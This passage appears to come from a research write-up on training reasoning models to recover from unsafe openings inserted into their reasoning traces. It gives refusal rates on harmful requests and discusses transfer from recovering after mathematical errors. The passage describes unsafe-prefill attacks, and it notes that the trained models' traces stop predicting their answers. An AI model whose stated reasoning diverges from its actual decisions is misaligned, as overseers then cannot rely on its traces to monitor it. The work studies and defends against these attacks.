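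The table shows the percentage of safe responses to 313 harmful requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning used the same requests without the openings.

| Model | Training | No inserted text | Unsafe opening | Whole trace replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 57.8 | 45.1 | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Ordinary | 96.8 | 79.2 | 70.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | With flawed openings | 99.7 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
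| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None | 68.7 | 49.2 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Ordinary | 99.0 | 80.5 | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | With flawed openings | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.5 |

Without inserted text, both kinds of training made the models almost completely safe on these requests. Only the unsafe openings showed how much the models with ordinary training still depended on their reasoning. The improvement extended to requests that hide their purpose, even with no inserted reasoning. On one such benchmark, the 8B model's share of safe responses rose from 72.9% to 88.8%.

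The errors could come from another model. The unsafe openings came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in training and from the 1.5B version in the tests. In another run, openings from Llama 3.2 1B worked about as well. Safe openings led to worse results than no openings, just as correct solutions did for Xu and colleagues. If the reasoning starts well, a model can earn the reward by continuing it, without learning to correct bad reasoning.

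The last column of the table shows how the models responded when the experimenters replaced the whole trace with unsafe reasoning and had them answer immediately, with no reasoning of their own. The models trained on flawed openings still gave safe responses at least 96% of the time. That is good for safety, but it means the trace no longer predicts the answer. When these models could write some of the reasoning, they often reconsidered openly. About 31% of the first reconsiderations came in the first quarter of the text they wrote, and 12% came in the last quarter.

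Peng and colleagues tested mathematics only on clean problems, where accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. It is therefore unknown whether their training also helps models recover from false steps. It is also unknown whether training on mathematical errors makes refusals more stable.

Results from existing models suggest that a model can have one of the two kinds of robustness without the other. In the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B recovered from a single false step in nearly 99% of continuations. Yet when its reasoning began with 200 words from the 1.5B model, its share of safe responses fell from 67.8% to 47.6%. Openings from the 1.5B model lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 only from 86.4% to 82.6%. The difference is partly due to the quality of the openings, since the 1.5B model solves 77.8% of these mathematics problems but responds safely to only 14%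 of the harmful requests.

There is also a reason to expect limited transfer from mathematical errors to harmful requests. Unlike many false steps, reasoning that goes along with a harmful request doesn't contradict the request. To reject such reasoning, the model needs a stable tendency to refuse. Peng and colleagues rewarded that tendency directly, while training on mathematical errors rewards only right answers.
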